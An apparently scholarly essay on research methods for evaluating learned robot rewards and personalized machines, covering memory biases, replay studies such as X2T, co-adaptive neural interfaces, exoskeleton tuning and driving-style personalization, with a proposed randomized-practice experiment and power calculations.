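If owners judge the arm from memory, waiting introduces new errors. One is hindsight bias, the effect of present knowledge on judgments about what we knew before (Groß and Bayen, 2021, *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*). *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of someone who guesses that talking uses 30 muscles, learns that the answer is 72, and then tends to remember the guess as closer to 72 than it was.

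This makes ratings depend on luck. Even with identical arms, only some owners will happen to see a spill, and that may affect whether they later say the route always looked dangerous or always looked safe. Researchers can reduce this difference by giving everyone the same summary of many simulated trips.

Asking people to ignore the outcome may reduce hindsight bias somewhat, but it does not eliminate it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who already knew an outcome gave it a lower probability when told to judge as if they didn't. A safer method is to have owners write down how often they expect spills before telling them the actual number.

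Past choices also bias memory. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies in which people misremembered information in ways that made the option they chose look better or the one they rejected look worse. Suppose people choose between two robots at the end of a session, as they did in the DemPref study, and pick the same one a month later. The second choice is not independent evidence, because the first may have changed what they remember. Researchers who plan to use a later choice as evidence should avoid asking for one beforehand.

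The peak-end rule says that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an early experiment in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds as the water warmed to 15°C. Most later chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more discomfort but ended more mildly.

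Suppose an owner sees nine deliveries from each of two arms and would rate them as follows:

| Arm | Ratings of the nine deliveries | Average | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 5, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Second | 4.5 every time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first arm is better on average, but an owner who remembers only the worst and last deliveries will prefer the second.

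Real memories are less selective than this. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, average, peak and final discomfort all influenced people's later ratings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the average best predicted how people remembered an ordinary day, and endings hardly mattered. Carrying coffee is probably more like an ordinary day than like the ice water, unless the coffee spills on the laptop.

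Studies disagree about how delay changes the effect. The same article cites evidence that peaks and endings lose influence somewhere between three and seven weeks. But *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes a film-clip experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman in which the length of the delay made no difference. A study can avoid relying on either result by having owners rate a random sample of recorded deliveries one by one.

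### Writing the criteria down first

A then-test applies the owner's present standards to the robot's old behavior. Researchers can also apply the owner's old standards to the robot's new behavior, if the owner wrote them down before meeting it. Together with the two ordinary ratings, this gives four combinations:

| | Standards before exposure | Standards after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Old behavior | First rating: 4.0 | Then-test or old recordings: 5.5 |
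| New behavior | Score on the written criteria: 5.8 | Final rating: 6.0 |

With these invented scores, the new behavior is better by 1.8 points on the old standards but by only 0.5 on the new ones. Both comparisons favor the learned reward, so the conclusion is the same under the beginner's standards and the experienced owner's. If the new behavior scored only 3.5 on the written criteria, the owner would have come to like something they originally wanted to avoid.

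Sawatzky and colleagues describe a medical precedent, Cantril's ladder. People describe the best and worst lives they can imagine, and these descriptions become the ends of a scale on which they rate their own life. At a later session they write new descriptions and, in some studies, also mark where the old ones fall on the new scale. If the steps are evenly spaced on a scale from 1 to 10, an old rating x converts to:

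converted rating = w + (x − 1)(b − w) / 9

Here w and b are the positions of the old worst and best descriptions on the new scale. Suppose an owner first rates the arm 4 and later rates it 6. If the owner now places the old worst description at 4 and the old best description still at 10, the first rating converts to 4 + 3 × 6 / 9 = 6, so the whole gain comes from a more lenient standard. Unlike a then-test, this doesn't require the owner to remember how the arm behaved, because the old descriptions are on paper.

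Precise wording may also keep standards from drifting. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* reports that explicitly worded scale labels helped reduce response shift. "Keeps the cup at least 35 centimeters from the laptop" is therefore better than "keeps the cup well away", and researchers can check it with a ruler. Owners who can't give a distance could sort animated paths into acceptable and unacceptable before the arm arrives.

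Criteria written in advance, like the lists written for outside raters, leave out what the owner learns later. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* notes that patients' goals changed during treatment, and that one patient said, "I never knew that I could feel like this." An owner may discover only after a week that the arm's noise is unbearable. Researchers can let owners add criteria later, as long as they date each addition and report scores with and without the additions.

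Writing criteria can also change the person who writes them. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989), a study of communication training with 37 hospital employees, found that rating themselves beforehand clearly affected how the employees rated themselves later. An owner who has just written a rule about the laptop may watch it more closely and demonstrate more carefully around it, which would alter the reward the robot infers. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning half the owners to write criteria and comparing the two groups' demonstrations.

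## Replaying recorded human input

Researchers can record the input a person gave one machine and feed it into another. Because the recording can't change, this tests how well the second machine works with someone who hasn't adjusted to it. By contrast, owners who judge a robot after living with it have been changed by the experience, even if they judge it from recordings.

Cheamanunkul and Freund replayed input in one direction, running people's recorded handwriting through a recognizer's original, fixed model. A study of gaze typing replayed input in both directions, which reveals more about whether people adapt to a particular machine.

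### How X2T learns from backspaces

*X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tested an interface for people who can't use a keyboard. Twelve participants looked at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam recorded their eyes. The default interface estimated where they were looking and picked the nearest word. The researchers calibrated it at the start of each condition and did not change it afterward, so it served as a fixed control.

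X2T builds on the default interface by learning from backspaces. It treats a deleted word as a mistake and a word left in place as correct, and learns to predict which words the person will keep. For each word it calculates:

score = (default interface's probability for the word) × (predicted probability that the person will keep it)

Suppose the default interface gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and "chair" 0.3. From earlier backspaces, X2T predicts that someone whose eyes look like this would keep "table" 20% of the time and "chair" 80% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives "table" a score of 0.10 and "chair" 0.24, so X2T types "chair".

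The 12 participants first made 250 selections with the default interface, which gave X2T some data to start from. They then made 250 with each interface, and half the participants used X2T first. To count errors, the researchers told participants which word to select. X2T was more accurate than the default for 10 of the 12. The default interface became less accurate during the session, perhaps because people moved or the light changed, while X2T kept its initial accuracy.

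This result doesn't show whether people also changed how they used their eyes. For example, someone might learn to look slightly past a word that the interface kept missing.

### Why one replay is not enough

Gao and colleagues swapped the recorded eye images between X2T and the default interface. They had X2T learn from and respond to the images recorded while people were using the default interface, and ran the images recorded with X2T through the default interface.

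| Inputs made while using | Run through the default interface | Run through X2T |
|---|---|---|
| The default interface | Live use | Replay |
| X2T | Replay | Live use |

X2T did worse on inputs people gave while using the default interface than on inputs they gave while using X2T. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the inputs must have differed. But people may have given clearer inputs while using X2T, perhaps by sitting more still, and clearer inputs would help any interface.

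In the second comparison, the default interface did worse than X2T on the same X2T inputs. Gao and colleagues conclude that people had adapted to X2T specifically, and had not merely produced inputs that were easier to read. The second comparison alone would not support this conclusion, because X2T might do better on any inputs just by being the better interface.

Even together, the two comparisons leave a gap. These invented accuracies show two situations in which both come out as they did in the study:

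| Inputs made for | Interface | Inputs clearer for any interface | Inputs suited to X2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 60% | 60% |
| Default | X2T | 70% | 70% |
| X2T | Default | 70% | 60% |
| X2T | X2T | 80% | 80% |

In the third column, X2T is 10 points better on any inputs, and the inputs made for X2T are 10 points clearer for either interface, so nobody has adapted to X2T in particular. Researchers need to check whether the default interface also does better on X2T's inputs than on its own to rule this out. The study collected the data for this check, but its argument relies on the other two comparisons. Its results are good evidence that people's inputs differed between the interfaces, but weaker evidence that the difference suited only X2T.

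Replay also requires a source of backspaces. The researchers knew the intended word, so they could have software delete every mistake. In live use, people deleted mistakes and kept correct words 98.6% of the time, so X2T got slightly cleaner feedback in the replay, which can't explain why it did worse there.

In a pilot test by the same researchers, one person selected among four buttons through a brain implant. X2T chose the right button 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the default interface on a replay of the same brain signals. Because the participant had produced those signals while using X2T, the 14.4-point gap could include adaptation to X2T as well as better decoding, and a single replay cannot separate the two.

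When every interface receives old recordings, a difference between them can't come from the user's adaptation. Gao and colleagues replayed handwriting samples from 60 people, collected by an earlier project, and X2T again beat a fixed interface (p < 0.0001). They also tested four people's trained interfaces on one another's writing. Each interface was between 46% and nearly 100% accurate on the writing of the person it had learned from, and at most about 6% accurate on anyone else's. They had distorted the drawings more and more over time to test whether X2T could adapt, so the gap might be smaller with ordinary handwriting.

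### Ratings that a replay can't supply

Participants in the gaze study rated the two interfaces on seven-point scales. X2T scored significantly higher on "the system selected the words I wanted" (5.42 against 4.50) and "the system improved over time" (4.75 against 3.17). Ratings of "I improved at using the system over time" did not differ significantly (4.42 against 4.08). If people did adapt to X2T, they seem not to have noticed much, so the adaptation would not have been found with a questionnaire alone.

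Replay can separate the causes of accuracy but not of endorsement, because users gave these ratings only for the two live pairings. Nobody used X2T with the inputs they had made for the default interface, so the study can't show how much of X2T's 0.92-point advantage on the first question came from the users' own adaptation.

Researchers could show people the sentences that each replay would have typed and ask them to rate those sentences. The ratings would reflect people's opinions of the output, but not of what the interface was like to use. Replay keeps the input the same, but the raters would already have used both interfaces, which may have changed how they judge the output.

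### Rewards inferred before and after exposure

Replay works for gaze typing because each selection is nearly independent of the last. When someone steers a robot arm, each command can depend on what the arm just did. A person may push a joystick to the right because the arm has drifted left, and replaying that push on an arm that hasn't drifted would send it off course. Researchers studying reward learning should therefore replay complete demonstrations instead of moment-by-moment commands.

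Replay studies can use the demonstrations collected for a washout study. An algorithm infers one reward from the demonstrations the owner gave before seeing the robot act and another from those given after a month of use. The settings and the number of demonstrations are the same both times.

Since different weights can produce the same behavior, researchers should compare behavior instead of weights. They can plan paths with the earlier and later rewards in the same new scenes, then score each set of paths with the other reward. Suppose the later reward's paths score 0.62 under the earlier reward, on the FLEX study's normalized scale, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. Because people are inconsistent, the researchers also need a baseline, which they can get by inferring two rewards from separate batches of early demonstrations and comparing them the same way. If those scores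 are about 0.93, then 0.62 is much lower than the owner's ordinary inconsistency would produce.

A drop shows that the demonstrations changed enough to affect what the robot does, but not whether they improved. If the researchers assigned the goal, they can calculate the regret of both rewards. Lower regret for the later reward would mean that teaching improved. If the later reward has higher regret and the user still prefers the behavior it produces, accommodation is a likely explanation.

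Hou and colleagues came close to this design when they compared demonstrations from before and after a robot's guidance, although they trained policies and did not infer rewards. They gave the learning algorithm one recording each time it queried for a demonstration. Policies trained on the later demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% in the group that had received gradually harder requests and zero in the group guided by EARLY (p < 0.001).

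Each algorithm received only its own group's recordings, so the algorithms may account for part of this gap. Swapping the recordings between algorithms, as the X2T study did, would help separate the algorithms' effect from the people's. If EARLY also learned better from the gradual group's demonstrations than from its own group's, the people in the gradual group had become better teachers for more than one algorithm.

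### Corrections depend on the robot that received them

Recorded corrections are harder to reuse than demonstrations, because people decide whether and when to step in by watching a particular robot. To test how much the robot matters, Wang and colleagues varied how often their scripted arm would have succeeded without intervention (25% or 75% of trials) and how legible it was, meaning how easily an observer could tell from a movement where it was heading. Some arms took an efficient path, some exaggerated their movement to reveal the target early, and some first headed toward other targets. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations.

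The researchers expected people to trust the competent arm and wait longer before correcting it. Instead, people corrected it earlier than the poor one when the movements were efficient or exaggerated. With exaggerated movement, they stepped in with an average of 16% of the path left for the competent arm and 4% for the poor one. With efficient movement, the figures were 14% and 5%. This analysis treated all of a person's corrections as independent, which the researchers say may have made the evidence look stronger than it was. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a necessary correction or made an unnecessary one, though a modest effect could easily have been missed with groups of ten.

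How reliably an uncorrected trial signals endorsement depends on how often the robot fails as well as on how attentive people are. The study's average rates imply the following for every 100 trials:

| | Poor robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail, left uncorrected | 75 × 0.113 = 8.5 | 25 × 0.028 = 0.7 |
| Would succeed, left uncorrected | 25 × 0.980 = 24.5 | 75 × 0.902 = 67.6 |
| Failures as a share of uncorrected trials | 26% | 1% |

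By this calculation, silence is a far less reliable endorsement of the poor robot than of the competent one. Wang and colleagues advise the reverse because they report shares of 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the competent one. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the study's other rates, and averaging over participants doesn't explain a discrepancy this large.

More recent work uses the timing of corrections as well as their content. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from a study of 120 people. Their method assumes that a person prefers the corrected path to the one the robot had planned, and that the person saw the robot's behavior getting worse just before the correction. Since nobody can observe what people truly value, they tested the learned values indirectly, by using them to infer the intended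 goal and to predict when a correction would come. Combining content and timing worked well on both tasks, and performance did not drop significantly for people whose corrections the model had never seen.

A model that works for new people may not work for new robots. If people correct a competent arm sooner than a clumsy one, a model trained on corrections to the competent arm may predict that people will correct the clumsy arm earlier than they actually would. Researchers could test this by training a model on corrections given to one robot and using it to predict those given to another.

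### Estimating how the user responds

Replay needs two machines and a recording from each. An alternative is to observe a person and a machine adapting together and use a statistical model to estimate the person's share of the adaptation. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, did this with 14 people who moved a cursor by tensing their forearms. A decoder converted 64 muscle signals, recorded by electrodes, into cursor movement. Participants followed a moving target for five minutes at a time while the decoder updated every 20 seconds.

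Within each 20-second window the decoder stayed fixed, and Madduri fitted a linear model of the person:

u ≈ E x + constant

Here u is the list of muscle signals, and x is what the person could see, which was the target's position and velocity and the cursor's error in each. E is a table of numbers for how strongly each muscle signal responds to each quantity in x. If E differs from one window to the next, the person appears to have adapted.

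Madduri varied how the decoder learned. When the decoder adapted slowly rather than fast, tracking improved more within a trial and the estimated E changed more. A stronger penalty on large decoder values made the decoder less sensitive, and people's estimated responses grew stronger to compensate, with no significant change in tracking error. Madduri also did something much like a replay by combining the average decoder from one starting point with the average estimated response of people whose decoder had the other starting point. Some but not all of the results differed from those of the matched pairs, and Madduri calls the effect subtle.

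Madduri and colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as a framework to "predict and shape" human–machine interactions. Gillam (2026) reports in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* that the researchers hope to use it in rehabilitation to draw out muscle activity that is hard to produce when instructed.

### Waggoner's objection

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, replied that these estimates describe the person and decoder together and do not, in general, identify the person's own adaptation. The paper's theorem shows that two different histories of user behavior can produce exactly the same series of estimates when the decoder changes over time, the estimates are made from finite windows of data, and the task's state depends on the decoder, the user and random noise.

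The proof constructs two systems. In System A, the user never changes and always responds by u = E\*x. In System B, the user's response is (E\* + Δ)x, where Δ changes over time. Waggoner chooses Δ so that, within each window:

Σ u xᵀ = E\* Σ x xᵀ

Linear regression depends on the data only through these two sums, so it returns E\* for both systems. Suppose one person always pushes with a strength of 3 per centimeter of error. Another pushes with a strength of 4 per centimeter in the first half of the window and 2 in the second, with the same spread of errors in each half. The estimate is 3 for both people, although the second person adapted.

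The proof therefore shows that a steady estimate doesn't guarantee a steady user. Madduri's conclusions rely on the opposite inference, that a changing estimate means a changing user. Waggoner says this fails too, because a new decoder changes the errors people face and so alters the estimate even if they respond by the same rule. For an exactly linear user, that isn't so. If u = E\*x and the inputs vary enough for Σ x xᵀ to have an inverse, then:

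Estimate = (Σ u xᵀ)(Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ = E\*(Σ x xᵀ)(Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ = E\*

The decoder can change which errors occur, but the errors cancel out of the formula, so the estimate for a fixed, linear user stays the same.

Real users can depart from this ideal in several ways. The inputs may not vary enough. If the cursor's velocity error is always twice its position error, the regression can't separate the person's responses to the two, just as a robot can't learn what its owner is avoiding if the laptop never moves. Random muscle fluctuations can also push the cursor off course, creating new errors. If a fluctuation lasts long enough to overlap with the errors it caused, the regression treats it as part of the person's response, which biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the decoder.

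A fixed but nonlinear response is probably the most serious difficulty for Madduri's experiment. A person might push in proportion to the error up to 2 centimeters and no harder beyond that. With errors of 1 centimeter, the estimated strength of the response, measured as push per centimeter of error, is 1. With errors of 4 centimeters, the person pushes only as hard as for 2, so the estimate is 0.5. If the decoder improves and errors shrink from 4 centimeters to 1, the estimate doubles even though the person's rule hasn't changed. Errors did shrink during Madduri's trials, and both the errors and the estimated response changed more with the slow decoder. A user with a fixed rule of this kind could produce that pattern.

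It is uncertain how linear the participants' behavior was. When Madduri used the model to reconstruct the cursor's path, it accounted for 72% of the variation in position and 75% in velocity, so the model is useful but not exact. There is separate evidence that people adapted. For all 14 participants, the muscle activity for a given intended direction changed significantly between the start and end of a trial, including the direction in which each signal was strongest. Smaller errors explain a shift in direction less easily than a change in strength, but this analysis grouped movements only by direction, so it doesn't completely remove the effect of the errors people faced.

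### Random probes

Waggoner regards the problem as a limit of the experiment's design and suggests ways to fix it. One is to add small random changes to the decoder:

D̃ = D + δ

Because δ is independent of anything the person does, the errors it causes can't result from the person's own fluctuations, so researchers can study how people respond to those errors specifically. Probes also supply variation that ordinary use may lack. They don't make a nonlinear user's responses linear, so researchers still need to compare responses to errors of the same size. Waggoner also suggests modeling the user's hidden state under explicit constraints, and running longer experiments with less frequent decoder restarts, which might separate temporary adjustments from lasting ones.

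Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving people a goal. In the 2023 study *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, experimenters showed participants a cost that depended on their own actions and the machine's. They randomly varied how fast the machine adapted, from not at all to an immediate full response. Because the experimenters had set the cost, they did not have to infer it from behavior. Like any design that assigns the reward, this one can't reveal whether a machine changes what people want for themselves.

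As a probe, researchers could have the coffee arm take a small detour on randomly chosen trips, passing 3 centimeters closer to a closed, empty laptop case than the owner has ever accepted, and record whether the owner steps in. The cup has to pass at the same distance from the case on every detour, even if the arm's usual route has changed. Suppose the owner corrects 60% of these detours in the first week and 20% in the fourth. The arm's learning can't explain the drop, because the detours are identical. The owner may have come to tolerate near misses, or may have learned that the arm always pulls away in time. Asking the owner to rate recordings of the same detours would help distinguish these explanations, because the owner doesn't have to decide whether to intervene while watching a recording.

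## An experiment that separates practice from judgment

Identical detours and recordings can show that a person has changed, but most studies still ask people to judge the robot they practiced with. The robot's reward and the person's familiarity with it then vary together. Researchers can separate the two by assigning practice at random and having everyone judge the same pair of behaviors. As an illustration, an experiment with the coffee arm could run as follows:

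1. Participants guide the arm across the table before they have seen it move by itself, and an algorithm infers a reward from each person's demonstrations.
2. The researchers pair people whose inferred rewards produce visibly different paths.
3. For a week, half the pairs practice with their own rewards. The other pairs swap, so each person lives with an arm that follows their partner's reward. No reward changes during the week.
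4. Everyone watches unlabeled recordings of two arms in new situations, one using their own reward and one using their partner's, and rates both.

Because the demonstrations are collected before exposure, a change in how people teach can't explain the result. Neither can their skill with the arm, since they only watch it at the end. The researchers can truthfully tell both groups that their arm learned from a person's demonstrations, so the study doesn't need the deception that a sham-learning robot requires. Each person practices with only one arm, so nothing carries over from one practice period to another. The groups can still differ in how much they have come to like or tolerate one particular way of carrying coffee, and the experiment measures that difference.

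### Splitting the preference in two

Suppose the average ratings on a seven-point scale are:

| Practiced with | Own reward | Partner's reward | Own minus partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Partner's reward | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Let o be the points a reward gains by being the rater's own, and f the points it gains because the rater practiced with it. In the top row, both advantages go to the same arm. In the bottom row, they go to different arms:

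o + f = 1.8

o − f = 0.2

Adding and subtracting the lines gives o = 1.0 and f = 0.8. A study with only the first group would show that people prefer their own reward by 1.8 points, although 0.8 of that comes from familiarity. With only the second group, the preference would be 0.2 points, and researchers might conclude that the algorithm had learned almost nothing specific to each person. If the second group had preferred the partner's arm by 1.8 points, o would be zero and familiarity would explain the first group's whole preference.

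Gao and colleagues similarly crossed two factors in their gaze-typing study, but people rated only the two live combinations. Here, every participant rates both arms.

### How many people it takes

Familiarity favors a person's own arm in one group and the partner's arm in the other, so the groups' preferences differ by 2f, or 1.6 points. If the own-minus-partner difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, the number of people needed for 80% power at the 5% level is:

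people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1.6² ≈ 25

Detecting a familiarity effect half as large, 0.4 points, would take about 98 people per group. With 25 per group, the study would have about a 94% chance of detecting the own-reward effect of 1.0.

With 25 people per group, the experiment could detect a familiarity effect but would not measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for f would run from about 0.25 to 1.35, so familiarity could be a minor bias or could matter more than the reward. The studies by Palan and colleagues and by Mehta and Losey each had 15 participants. A study of that size, split into two groups, would detect a familiarity effect of 0.8 only about a third of the time.

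Having each person rate the arms in several scenes and averaging the ratings would remove some of the noise. If this reduced the standard deviation from 2 to 1.5, about 14 people per group would be enough to detect the original effect.

### Choosing and disguising the other reward

Swapping rewards within pairs keeps a reward's general quality from being mistaken for personal fit. Suppose one partner's reward produces smoother paths, and both partners rate it a point higher as a result. That raises one person's own-minus-partner difference by a point and lowers the other's by a point, so the pair's average stays the same. For this to work within each group, both partners need the same practice condition, and the analysis should treat the pair as the unit. Each group then needs 26 people instead of 25, so that everyone has a partner.

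A study by He and colleagues of chatbot judgments used a comparable control. It tested whether an AI model predicted a person's choices better from examples of that person's own choices or from examples of other annotators' choices. The person's own examples worked better for 15 of 21 people on harmlessness and 20 of 21 on helpfulness. The harmlessness result is much weaker, because 15 or more would occur about 4% of the time if both kinds of example were equally useful. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more. Likewise, a robot that has seen only one or two demonstrations may have learned a reward that would fit almost anyone.

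Raters must be able to see the difference between the arms without knowing whose reward each one uses. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, only 47% of participants clearly noticed differences between the automated driving styles, and another 50% noticed them partially. If raters can't tell two coffee paths apart, equal ratings provide no evidence about either reward, so researchers should run a pilot to test whether raters notice the difference.

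People can recognize their own behavior from irrelevant details. In pilot tests for *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues found that some people recognized their own simulated driving from quirks of the equipment. One remembered stopping early because the brake was tight. The researchers adjusted the brake and steering, smoothed out sideways jitter, changed the scenery and the other cars, and showed the driving tasks in a different order. The coffee arms need the same kind of disguise as in a matching test.

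The researchers should then ask people which arm they think is theirs. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people rated four AI models from 0 to 100 on preference and on how likely each was to be personalized to them, and the two ratings were positively correlated. This could be because people like what they believe is personalized, or because they assume that whatever they like is personalized.

Comparing guesses with the truth is more informative. If 80% of people who practiced with their own reward identify it correctly, but only 20% of people who practiced with their partner's reward correctly identify their own, then most people in both groups are choosing the arm they practiced with. If 80% are right in both groups, people recognize their own style, and some of the 1.0-point own-reward effect may come from pride.

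### Learned settings against random and altered ones

Exoskeleton researchers often test a learned setting by asking the wearer to choose between it and an alternative, so the result depends heavily on which alternative they offer. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) tuned four control parameters for 13 people in three trials each. An algorithm generated possible settings, a neural network trained on earlier preference data ranked them, and the wearer chose between highly ranked options. In fewer than 50 choices, the method found a setting that people preferred to random ones 88% of the time on average.

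Random settings are a weak comparison because a good generic setting could also beat them often. If it did so 80% of the time, learning from the individual would explain only 8 of the 38 percentage points by which the 88% result exceeds chance. A large generic contribution is plausible because the network started from existing preference data. Participants had also spent the main session trying settings that the algorithm expected them to like, which may have made the final setting more familiar than a random one. Adding another participant's learned setting to the validation session would address the first problem, and assigning practice at random would address the second.

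A harder test compares the learned setting with slightly changed versions of it. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, inferred a reward from eight people's choices between patterns of assistance. The reward, much like the coffee arm's, was a weighted sum of features. The six features here covered the strength and timing of the push in each direction. Everyone first walked for 10 minutes with the same fixed setting, then made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each option.

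After a rest, participants compared their preferred setting with altered versions in random order, with no algorithm learning from their answers. The researchers changed the peak strength by 2 newton-meters and the timings by 7% of the stride. Most people kept choosing their original setting, but the validation failed for four of the eight participants when the researchers changed the rise times (how long the push took to build up).

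Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to rise time when the peak's strength and timing suit them. The algorithm may also have inferred the wrong rise time, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. Successful choices are ambiguous too, because some altered settings were unlike anything the wearer had tried. The original peaks ranged from 5 to 8 newton-meters, so lowering a preferred peak of 6 by 2 gives 4, which nobody had experienced. People may have rejected that setting partly because it felt strange.

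All eight people ended with a setting different from the one they had used for familiarization, which Ramella and colleagues take as a sign that participants preferred to adjust it. But the algorithm drew its options from a set of 40 random patterns, so people were almost certain to end with a different setting. The timing of the backward push is better evidence of a preference. The push peaked at 15% of the stride during familiarization, and everyone's final choice was near 10%, the earliest value available. Ten minutes of practice evidently did not make people stick with the familiar timing. But because they all chose nearly the same timing, another participant's setting would have satisfied each person's preference for an earlier push almost as well as their own.

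In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one participant ranked prosthesis settings while an algorithm searched for the most comfortable one. The participant then compared the algorithm's result with a generic setting and the setting that had started the search, and ranked the starting setting highest. The search may have failed, or the participant may have grown attached to the starting setting. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had only one participant and didn't randomly assign starting points.

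Schäfer and colleagues also altered people's preferred hip settings, but measured energy use instead of asking which version people liked. Shifting the timings by up to 8% of the stride made no significant difference to energy use. People might still have preferred their original timings for comfort, so measuring energy use can't replace asking people to choose between settings.

The closest precedent for randomized practice is the exoskeleton training study by Poggensee and Collins. After training, the continued optimization group saved more energy with customized assistance than with the generic setting, while the re-optimization group saved less. This difference could reflect a large effect of practice on the value of a personal setting, or it could reflect the settings themselves, because each group's customized settings came from its own version of the optimization. To separate these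 causes, both groups would have had to try both sets of settings, as the two groups with coffee arms do.

### Cars that drive like their owners

The experiment treats the reward behind a person's demonstrations as that person's own. But people may want a robot to act differently than they do, and research on automated cars has tested this directly.

Basu and colleagues had 15 students drive through a simulated town and expressway. In a later session, the students rated four disguised driving styles (their own, another student's, aggressive and defensive) on four driving tasks. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the students preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own (p = 0.0121).

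This analysis treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the available options don't explain the result. On three of the four tasks, the aggressive and defensive cars were on average more aggressive than the participants, so random choices would have biased the result in the opposite direction.

The students nevertheless believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. Someone who says a robot "does it the way I do" may therefore mean only that they like how the robot does it.

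*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that imitates a driver and can make the imitation more aggressive or more cautious. In a simulator, 24 people rode with an imitation of their own driving, an aggressive version, a cautious version, and one that varied other aspects of their style. More than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the imitation, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one, so a car that is always somewhat more cautious than its owner would not suit everyone either. Ratings of similarity correlated only weakly to moderately (0.16 to 0.34) with ratings of the car's trustworthiness, competence and intelligence.

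Trust may affect how much people want a robot to behave as they do. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people to read descriptions of driving conditions and give both the speed they would drive and the speed they would want from an automated car. They tended to want the car to drive slightly slower than they would. The gap was largest among people with little trust in automated cars and almost vanished among those with the most. If trust grows with experience, a speed that suits a new owner could be too slow for them a year later. But the study compared different people at one time, and asking for both speeds together may have encouraged similar answers.

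In more recent studies, people strongly preferred personalized cars, but the alternatives they were offered leave the reason uncertain. In *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), 50 people preferred a personalized system to a baseline 76% of the time on one route and 72% on another. The researchers also compared how different drivers' models behaved in the same scenes, but they did not test whether people preferred the personalized system to another driver's model, so a system that simply drove better than the baseline could have been preferred as often.

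In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a system that learned a car's speed along a route from the moments when drivers pressed a pedal or changed the set speed. They did not assume that drivers wanted the car to imitate them. For pedal presses, the system averaged the driver's speed with its own earlier plan, because people tend to react late and too strongly. In a simulator, 43 drivers rated their satisfaction with the speed at 3.06 out of 5 for the fixed system and 4.14 for the learning one. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from about 55% to 23%.

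All participants used the fixed system first, because the learning system needed their interventions from those drives. By the final rating, they had driven the same 4.5-kilometer route eight times, including two practice drives. The fixed system never exceeded the speed limit, so many drivers might have liked a profile learned from any impatient driver. Letting participants try another driver's learned profile would have tested this and added only one more drive and questionnaire.

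Schwager and colleagues report that several drivers preferred the learning system's speeds but gave the fixed system a higher general rating, mainly because the learning system didn't explain what it was doing. Recordings of the coffee arm would remove some influences of this kind, since both arms would appear without displays or explanations.

Given these findings, a small own-reward effect could mean that the algorithm failed to infer the reward, or that it accurately inferred the reward behind the demonstrations but the person wanted a more careful robot. Researchers can check by adding a third recording in which the arm uses the person's own reward with more weight on avoiding the laptop. If people consistently prefer that version, their demonstrations alone were not enough to determine what they wanted.

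### Why adjusting for measured adaptation is weaker

Randomized practice takes a lot of time, because half the participants spend a week with someone else's robot. Researchers might instead measure how much each person has adapted, for example by counting the near misses they let pass, and adjust the ratings statistically. But people who adapt readily may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

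Suppose half the participants are easygoing and rate every arm a point higher than the other half, who are fussy. Each person uses one arm for a week and then rates it. Suppose also that adaptation has no effect on the ratings.

| | Arm with own reward | Arm with partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing people | 6.0, adapted | 5.0, adapted |
| Fussy people | 5.0, adapted | 4.0, not adapted |

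The averages are 5.5 and 4.5, so the own reward is better by 1.0 point. If the researchers compare only people who adapted, the averages are 5.5 and 5.0, and the advantage shrinks to 0.5. This adjustment attributes half the reward's effect to adaptation, even though adaptation had no effect. More participants wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from comparing a mixed group with an entirely easygoing one.

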